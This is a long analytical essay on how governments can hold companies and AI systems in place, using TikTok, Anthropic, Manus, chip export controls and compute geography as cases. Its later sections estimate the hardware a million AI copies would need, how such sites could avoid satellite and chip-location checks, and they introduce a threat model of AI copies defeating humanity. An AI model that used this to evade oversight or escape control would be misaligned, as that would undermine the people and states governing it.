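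The licence might involve no continuing cooperation if the joint venture's engineers can maintain the software alone once ByteDance hands over its copy. But if they need regular updates from ByteDance, it would be difficult to say that the two companies have no operational relationship. Retraining the algorithm on American data does not show that the engineers can work alone, because a company can retrain software without being able to maintain all the underlying code. Four months after the sale, Senator Markey (2026) complained that the joint venture had disclosed little about its safeguards.

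Ballou's petition, which includes claims from a former employee, alleges that the American and worldwide businesses still share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees can obtain aggregated data about American users. If true, these allegations would be strong evidence against the government's position, but no court has tested them yet.

The court may dismiss the case without deciding whether the sale met the law. Two of the petitioners own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta, and the third is the former employee. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that they missed a 90-day deadline and have no injury that entitles them to sue. In July 2026 the appeals court left these objections to the judges who will hear the main case, which was still undecided in mid-November.

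The government has meanwhile relaxed an older restriction. A 2022 law bans TikTok from federal employees' work devices if ByteDance, or a company that ByteDance owns, provides it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that "owned" means a controlling stake, so 19.9% is not enough. The lawyers reasoned that people would call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta but would not say the same of an investor with a few shares. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks this reading in its headline, which ends "‘Owned’ No Longer Means ‘Owned’". In August, the White House budget director allowed TikTok on government devices again in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

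The lawyers' reading of "owned" is plausible, but their opinion is weak evidence that ByteDance has really lost control. They relied heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts, and they took as given the president's finding that the sale qualified under the 2024 law.

American ownership has raised a different worry about political influence. Within days of the sale, users accused TikTok of suppressing posts critical of Trump, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation. The joint venture blamed a power failure at a data centre.

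### Grindr and India

An earlier American demand led to a much simpler sale. The Chinese games company Beijing Kunlun Tech had bought Grindr, a Californian dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, in stages in 2016 and 2018. In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, required Kunlun to sell it. Officials did not publish their reasons, but Grindr held users' locations, private messages and, in some cases, HIV status, information that someone could use to blackmail them. Kunlun sold Grindr to an American-led group in 2020 for about $600 million, more than twice what it had paid.

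Kunlun had bought an existing American company with its own staff and software, so it could resell the whole business without exporting technology from China. The sale also closed before China added recommendation algorithms to its export control list. Kunlun needed only one government's approval to sell, and a buyer could run the app without Kunlun's help.

India gave ByteDance no chance to sell TikTok. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops, the government banned it and 58 other Chinese apps. It made the ban permanent the following January. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than it had in the United States.

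| | Grindr in the US | TikTok in the US | TikTok in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's demand | Sell | Sell or lose app stores and hosting | Stop operating |
| Where the owner developed or acquired the main software | United States | China | China |
| Result | Full sale in about a year | Partial sale 21 months after the law passed | Ban without a sale |
| What the owner kept | Sale proceeds | Sale proceeds, 19.9%, the algorithm and some operations | No Indian users |

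ByteDance lost its Indian users and still grew, reaching about 1.9 billion users worldwide, according to Ballou's petition. That counts against a strong version of the large-market claim, much as Google's departure from China did. But TikTok earned little money in India, so the ban cost ByteDance far less than the number of users suggests. India also didn't offer ByteDance the option to sell, so the ban does not show whether it would have sold to keep that market.

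### How much the threat achieved

The effect of the American law can be judged by comparing the final deal with Project Texas, which ByteDance had already offered by 2023. Gordon says the main difference between the two is ownership. ByteDance went from owning all of TikTok's American business to owning less than a fifth of the company that now runs the app, and it probably would not have agreed to this without the threat of a ban. This is fairly good evidence that multinational companies stay tied to large markets.

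The threat of a ban was real despite the year of extensions. The companies that served TikTok cut it off when they expected the law to apply, and the app stores kept it out for almost four weeks, even after Trump had promised not to enforce the ban. ByteDance kept reaching Americans because the president chose not to use the law, not because it had found a way to do so without those companies.

The size of the market may also have contributed to his reluctance. The owner of an app with 170 million users has a lot to lose from a ban, but a ban would also disappoint those users, many of whom vote. The threat may therefore become harder to carry out as an app becomes more popular. India did ban an app with even more users, but during a border conflict, when few politicians wanted to defend a Chinese company.

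ByteDance's retention of the algorithm is better evidence of the threat's limits. The United States could take away ByteDance's customers, but the technology they valued was under Chinese export rules, and ByteDance kept it under the final terms. The company's Cayman Islands charter didn't protect it from either government. The outcome gives some support to the home-country claim, since ByteDance's engineers and most important software were in China, where it has its headquarters.

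ByteDance has clearly given up most of its legal ownership, but it is less certain whether it has given up control. A good test would be whether the joint venture could keep TikTok running if ByteDance ended the licence, either by choice or on China's orders. If the app would soon stop working properly, ByteDance and the Chinese government still have considerable power over it.

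## How AI developers depend on states, customers and cloud providers

ByteDance could store TikTok's American data on Oracle's servers because a video app runs on ordinary hardware that many companies rent out. But advanced AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which most developers rent from a few suppliers. The finances of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, show how an AI developer depends on its customers and suppliers. Anthropic had to disclose its main contracts and risks when it filed in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq.

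### Anthropic's customers

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The two-thirds from the United States would put it in Rugman and Verbeke's home-region group, even without counting sales in Canada or Mexico. About 47% of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which offer Claude to their cloud customers.

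Anthropic does not depend heavily on any single customer. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and no customer provided more than 10% of it, although the five largest together provided about 25% (Sacra's *Anthropic*). Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Because its revenue is spread across many customers, a single government would have to restrict many of them at once to do the company serious harm, and the American government could do this most easily.

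### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic cannot leave its suppliers so easily. It has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The four largest cloud agreements are listed below. The amount for Google comes from Anthropic's November filing, and the other terms come from the October filing, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

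| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | The same, but it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

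Anthropic owes the first three suppliers their minimum payments even if it uses less capacity. Suppose a developer must pay a cloud provider 10 a year until 2033. If it moves half of its work to a foreign provider that charges 5, it pays 15 a year for the same amount of computing, so leaving is expensive even though it doesn't own the data centres. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The share of assets held abroad is a good enough measure of such ties for carmakers, but it would leave out most of this one.

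Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI are less binding, but SpaceXAI can cancel them too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, warns that the capacity they provide could end before its replacement is ready. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is conditional or can end early, so the total overstates what Anthropic must pay in all circumstances.

Some suppliers also invest in the AI developers they supply. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion under an April agreement and may add up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Both companies also compete with Anthropic, which could lose chips, financing and a sales channel at once if its relationship with either broke down.

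Anthropic uses software that divides work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which has made it less dependent on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But all four chip designers and the four cloud suppliers in the table are American, so the US government can put pressure on Anthropic through companies it already regulates, as it did to TikTok through the app stores. The contracts tie Anthropic to American companies more than to American territory, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have data centres abroad.

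Anthropic's governance depends on Delaware law. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and a special share that will give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. If the trust and the founders disagreed over these rights, a court would have to decide what they meant. Anthropic therefore depends on a legal system to uphold its governance, though another jurisdiction might be able to supply similar rights.

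### The dispute with the US Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department under its newer title of Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence from the later court opinion:

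| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept all lawful uses by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

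Officials labeled Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk after a disagreement over contract terms. They usually worry about this risk when a foreign adversary might tamper with a product. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by its contractors on Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk of the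 kind the law covers. The ruling left the military's exclusion of Claude in force. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering further review (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). The lost contract was worth $200 million, which would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion even if it had all been due in one year. Revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. It might have risen faster without the label, but the label did not cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

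The department was acting mainly as a customer that wanted different terms. Anthropic could refuse, lose the customer and keep operating in the United States, much as Google gave up its censored Chinese search site and kept its business elsewhere. Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse a law that applied to all its American sales.

Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic, because the department can decline to buy from a foreign company at least as easily as from an American one, and most of Anthropic's revenue and computing would still have depended on American companies. In April the Financial Times reported that British officials were trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London, and that their ideas included a second stock listing. A larger London office would have added to the American business without replacing it. In October Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq.

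The government could also have made it difficult for Anthropic to move abroad. In June it imposed an export control on the company's models, and Roytburg reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. The control evidently did not stop Anthropic's growth, since revenue rose 47% in the following quarter. Still, a government that can restrict foreign access to a model can probably stop the developer from taking it abroad.

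The dispute shows that a company can be firmly tied to a state and still refuse some of its demands. It doesn't separate the home-country claim from the large-market claim, because the United States is both Anthropic's home and its main market.

### Two Chinese developers in Hong Kong

MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, sell mostly in different markets. MiniMax is headquartered in Shanghai and incorporated in the Cayman Islands. According to its prospectus, it made over 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu, which is based in Beijing and incorporated in China, sold mostly within mainland China.

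MiniMax should therefore have more reason than Zhipu to follow foreign governments' rules. Its foreign sales have already brought it before a court in California, where Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September 2025, alleging that its video generator copied their characters. But MiniMax is still a small company, with revenue of about $53 million in those nine months, and its managers and researchers are mostly in China. Its sales figures alone do not show whether it would obey China or a foreign government if their demands conflicted.

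### China's order to undo the Manus sale

Manus went further than MiniMax by trying to leave China altogether. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and reincorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes the reincorporation to American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms.

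Meta announced in late December 2025 that it had bought Manus, for a little over $2 billion according to most reports. In January China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and investment abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then prohibited the deal in the spring and ordered the companies to reverse it.

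The legal basis was national security. The commission houses the office that reviews foreign investment in China for security risks, under rules in force since January 2021. The rules include indirect investment but apply only to investment in China, so officials apparently regarded Manus as a Chinese business even though it was incorporated and headquartered in Singapore. They published little of their reasoning. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

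Meta obeyed China's order and by June had ended its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026)). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data dating from 29 December onwards, when Meta owned the company. Affected users had until 23 August to back up their work (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the founding team as back in control. Manus's future shareholders had not yet been decided, and the Chinese technology group Tencent might become the largest.

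China was both the home country and a very large market for DiDi and ByteDance. Manus had stopped offering its service in China when it moved, so it had no Chinese customers to lose. China's power over Manus is easier to explain by where the company began and where its founders were. This supports the home-country claim, although "home" here means the country Manus had left, not where it had its headquarters.

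Meta's compliance may have had a different cause. Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China, but Chinese companies advertise heavily on them to reach customers abroad. Meta attributed about $18 billion of its 2024 revenue, roughly 11%, to China. China could have threatened this business, which is worth many times what Meta paid for Manus. Meta's response is therefore consistent with the large-market claim, but without a public threat it is hard to tell how much this risk influenced Meta.

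Moving to Singapore helped Manus attract American money that a Chinese company would have struggled to raise. But it had moved only a few months before the sale. China would probably have less power over a company that had spent ten years in Singapore, with its founders and research based there.

### Countries that developers refuse to serve

AI companies also set their own limits on where they do business, beyond those that governments impose. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has never officially offered its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who had been using its models anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel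 such customers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance rival models or military projects.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly what the Pentagon contract was worth. This counts against a strong version of the large-market claim, because Anthropic gave up customers from China, the world's second-largest economy, and still grew extremely fast. But it gave up less than China's size suggests, because China already required providers of public chatbots to go through security assessments and follow its censorship rules, so American developers could not have sold freely there. Refusing these customers also fitted the American government's policy.

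Anthropic's rule is based on ownership, so a Chinese-owned company could not avoid it by incorporating in Singapore. Manus built its first agent partly on Claude. It would lose access to Claude if Chinese companies came to own more than half of it, but it could keep that access if Tencent became its largest shareholder with a smaller stake. Manus may therefore have to consider both the Chinese government and an American supplier when choosing its investors.

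### Permission to buy chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers many chips made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them because both the design and the manufacturing equipment use American technology. In 2023 it extended the requirement to chips that companies headquartered in China buy for use in other countries. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by setting up an affiliate in Singapore to buy the chips, though it may be able to rent them there from someone else.

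Individual companies can face stricter limits. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it any product covered by American export rules. A year later, Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This shows that a developer can train a useful model without American chips, though not necessarily as cheaply or on the same scale.

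The American government also changes its terms. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip previously barred from export there because it was too powerful, in return for 25% of the revenue. Most multinationals have not had to worry about getting permission to buy equipment, because several countries can supply ordinary machines and parts. An AI developer can depend on the United States for chips even if its headquarters, customers and charter are elsewhere. That tie will weaken if Huawei and other chipmakers catch up.

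### When other companies run the model

In each of these cases, governments acted through organisations that had executives, contracts and money to lose. Governments can apply the same pressure to an AI system only as long as such an organisation runs it and can turn it off.

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. If an agent orders $1 million of parts without authority, for example, a court might make the company that deployed it honour the purchase or might cancel the deal, but the supplier would have a company to sue in either case.

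The developer matters less once it publishes a model's open weights, the parameters that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The Chinese developer Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. Sacra reports that American providers such as Fireworks run the model on servers in the United States, and that one of the coding tool Cursor's models is built on an earlier version. China could order Moonshot to stop publishing new models, but that would not remove the copies Fireworks already has. The US government could order Fireworks to stop running them, because Fireworks is an American company with American customers.

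## Where AI hardware and power are, and how quickly they can move

If Fireworks were a Brazilian company with servers in Brazil, the American government would probably need Brazil's help to stop it from running Kimi. A government's influence over AI systems therefore depends partly on how many other countries can house the hardware and how quickly an owner could move it.

### Computing capacity by country and owner

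The most detailed figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of computing capacity, so its chips are slower on average.

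*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looked at working machines instead of chip shipments. It found that about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. Germany, Japan and France, which were long leaders in scientific computing, now have marginal shares, according to Epoch AI.

The Chinese share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total capacity. (One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.)

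By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But its *AI Chip Owners* notes that a chip's owner is often not its user, and that American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. For example, a chip in Malaysia can belong to an American company and run a model for a Japanese customer.

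Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction for the whole industry, which they divide into 137 activities. Swiss companies take part in nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. The pattern is reversed in Vietnam, where one activity is linked to Vietnamese companies and four take place in the country. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

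Small amounts of capacity are much more widely available. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in 39 countries. Thirty of these countries had regions with the graphics chips that run AI models. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

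New investment may spread capacity further. The value of announced foreign projects in the digital economy rose by 47% in 2025, according to UNCTAD, although announcements show only what companies intend to build. One of the largest is ByteDance's $40.6 billion data centre project in Brazil, which would pay for about one gigawatt of computing at Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. Because of the American export rules, ByteDance may need permission from the US government as well as Brazil's.

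### The largest sites

The table lists the five largest AI data centres by power in Epoch AI's latest ranking, with a large Chinese site for comparison. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
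| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Such rankings go out of date quickly. Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 megawatts in September, and in early November it was still behind New Carlisle in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The power estimates are also rough. About 80% should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could plausibly have anything from 890 to 1,740 megawatts. Chip quality also matters. In the table, Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger.

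Epoch AI's full list has 99 sites, most of them in the United States, including 15 in Texas. The list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an error range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing.

### What holds a site in place

In some places, large data centres wait years for a grid connection. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, said that big new sites might wait up to seven years. Some developers install their own generators instead. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The company chose which state to ask for a permit, but it still needed one, and the turbines had to be close to the chips.

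Nearly all the electricity AI servers use turns into heat. By September 2025 Colossus 2 had 121 large chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. Owners cannot simply put AI servers into old data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that even Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, now near the end of its life, strains older buildings.

AI chips depend on suppliers in very few countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply. An owner who lost a site would therefore struggle to buy replacements and would want to move the old chips. Huawei offers only a limited alternative, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

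Finally, hardware breaks. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate, a site with 160,000 chips would have about 60 hardware faults a day. Many faults need only a restart, but others need a technician and a spare part.

These ties slow a move but don't prevent it. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years. But SpaceXAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. A rich company with chips, turbines and a cooperative government could therefore probably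 replace a site of that size in less than a year.

### Power for a million copies

How much hardware a population of AI copies needs depends on how many copies, meaning independent streams of work, can share a server. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters that take up one byte each, or about a terabyte in total. It would fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has 1.128 terabytes of fast memory and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home. All the copies on a server use the same stored parameters, so the parameters take up about one terabyte even if the server runs fifty copies.

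If each server runs 50 copies, a million copies need 20,000 servers, which draw 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's method adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and other site needs. The next table also shows the results for 5 and 500 copies per server.

| Copies per server | Servers | Chips | Power for servers | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 1,600,000 | 2,000 MW | 2,700–3,200 MW |
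| 50 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 200 MW | 270–320 MW |
| 500 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 20 MW | 27–32 MW |

All three rows are possible. The parameters leave 128 gigabytes of the server's memory free, and the copies need that memory to keep track of what they have read and written. If each copy works on long documents and needs 25 gigabytes, only five copies fit.

At the other extreme, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while each user received 20 to 22. Each server therefore handled about 700 users at once. But DeepSeek's model was smaller, at 671 billion parameters, and used only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also spread the model over many linked servers, which left more memory free on each one, and used other servers to read users' prompts. A server hidden in a warehouse and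 working alone would run far fewer copies.

The number of copies per server is probably rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer servers use more power (about 15 kilowatts for eight chips at Colossus 2), but each chip does the work of about two and a half H100s.

In the middle case, a million copies would need about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Enough hardware for a million copies has therefore already crossed borders illegally. But most of it went to a country whose government wanted the chips,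 and getting chips into such a country is much easier than hiding them from the host state.

### How visible the hardware is

Epoch AI finds large sites by looking in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and by searching for building and air-quality permits. It can sometimes tell whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* judged one building to be operating in May 2026 because the cooling fans appeared to be turning and cars were parked outside.

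A single 300-megawatt site would be hard to hide from this kind of search, but copies that work independently do not need to be in one place. In the middle case, twenty sites with about 11 megawatts of computing each could together run a million copies, and Epoch AI could easily miss all of them. Epoch AI notes that some standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious external cooling.

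The host state has better information than satellite watchers, because its utilities know who uses 11 megawatts and its inspectors can enter the building. Governments may eventually be able to check chips' locations remotely as well. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing American interest in doing this to catch smugglers. In one approach, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending the message, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This can confirm that a chip is where its owner says, but it cannot find a chip that never replies.

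### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners are the closest precedent for moving this much power-hungry hardware. Their specialised computers compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new bitcoins. Miners need cheap electricity and an internet connection but no local customers, so in this respect they are more like a self-supporting population of AI copies than a carmaker is.

In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and within weeks provinces such as Inner Mongolia and Sichuan ordered mines to close. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the computing power used to mine Bitcoin.

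| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between May and early July 2021. It returned to its previous peak by December, about five months after the low point. Some of the recovery came from new machines that manufacturers shipped directly to other countries, so the five months does not measure how long a typical Chinese machine took to move. China's share had also been falling before the ban, from about 75% in September 2019.

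The zero for August is almost certainly wrong, because the estimate jumped to 22% in September and nobody could have built that many mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to a few large mining groups, and miners can disguise these addresses. The researchers concluded that many had kept mining secretly in China. Bitcoin used roughly 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at the time, or about 11 gigawatts on average, so China's share would have been over 2 gigawatts. If the September estimate is even roughly right, miners hid about ten times the power that the servers in the middle case need, although some local officials may have chosen not to look for it.

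Kazakhstan attracted cryptocurrency miners with cheap coal power and a border with China, but its grid ran short of electricity in autumn 2021. In late January 2022 the grid operator cut off the miners' power. The government later raised their electricity charges, shut unregistered mines and introduced licences. Miners who had moved to escape one government soon depended on another, a quick version of Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

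The United States ended up with the largest share of mining, even though miners did not need American customers. This somewhat supports the legal-order claim, because miners who had just lost their sites had good reason to value secure property and contracts. But the United States also had cheap power in places like Texas and investors willing to pay for new mines, so the law was probably only part of the attraction.

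### Why AI hardware would move differently

AI servers are harder to install than cryptocurrency mining machines. A typical mining machine drew about 3 kilowatts, worked independently and could run in a shipping container cooled by fans. The best AI servers need liquid cooling and fast links to one another. American export rules can also restrict where owners send them.

Transporting the servers is the easy part of moving an AI data centre. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 20,000 servers in the middle case weigh 2,600 tonnes, or about 26 loads for a large cargo aircraft. The owner can take the computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the data centre's cost, but has to leave the buildings, cooling and power connections behind.

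AI operators also depend less on cheap electricity than Bitcoin miners do. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $26 billion. If it lasts five years, that is $5.2 billion a year, compared with about $0.5 billion a year for electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator could pay double for power without much effect on total costs, so more countries are suitable for AI than for Bitcoin mining. But in the middle case, a five-month interruption would waste about $500 million of the equipment's useful life. This gives an owner a strong reason to comply with a host state's demands, or to prepare a second site before refusing them.

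### Open weights

When a model's weights are open, only the hardware still has to move. Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and would fit on three of the eight-chip servers, which together draw 30 kilowatts. A university or a mid-sized company could run it, and once enough people have downloaded it, no government can recall every copy.

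This mattered less when open models were further behind closed ones. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at almost 10 months around December 2024, then narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch AI puts the best open models an average of three months behind on its own index of model capability. According to Willison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of K3, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it was announced in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

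An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged closed ones by 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the usual rankings may make open models look closer than they are. Even with a ten-month lag, anyone with enough hardware can soon run a model about as capable as today's best.

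*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governments should allow wide distribution of weights, put safeguards on the hardware, and monitor computing at the sites where it happens. This is more realistic than trying to recall files, and the concentration of chips in a few countries and companies makes it easier. But it would do little about someone running a few copies on three servers. Smuggled chips and hidden Bitcoin mines suggest that it could also miss many small sites, especially in countries that do not want to look for them.

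## Whether AI systems without legal standing would be more or less tied to states

The police can still question a person who runs a few copies of an open model on three servers. Some writers worry about a harder case, in which a huge number of copies pursue their own aims and work together against people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, set out this worry in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He argues that AIs about as capable as a skilled person working from a computer could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, even if they weren't much cleverer than people.

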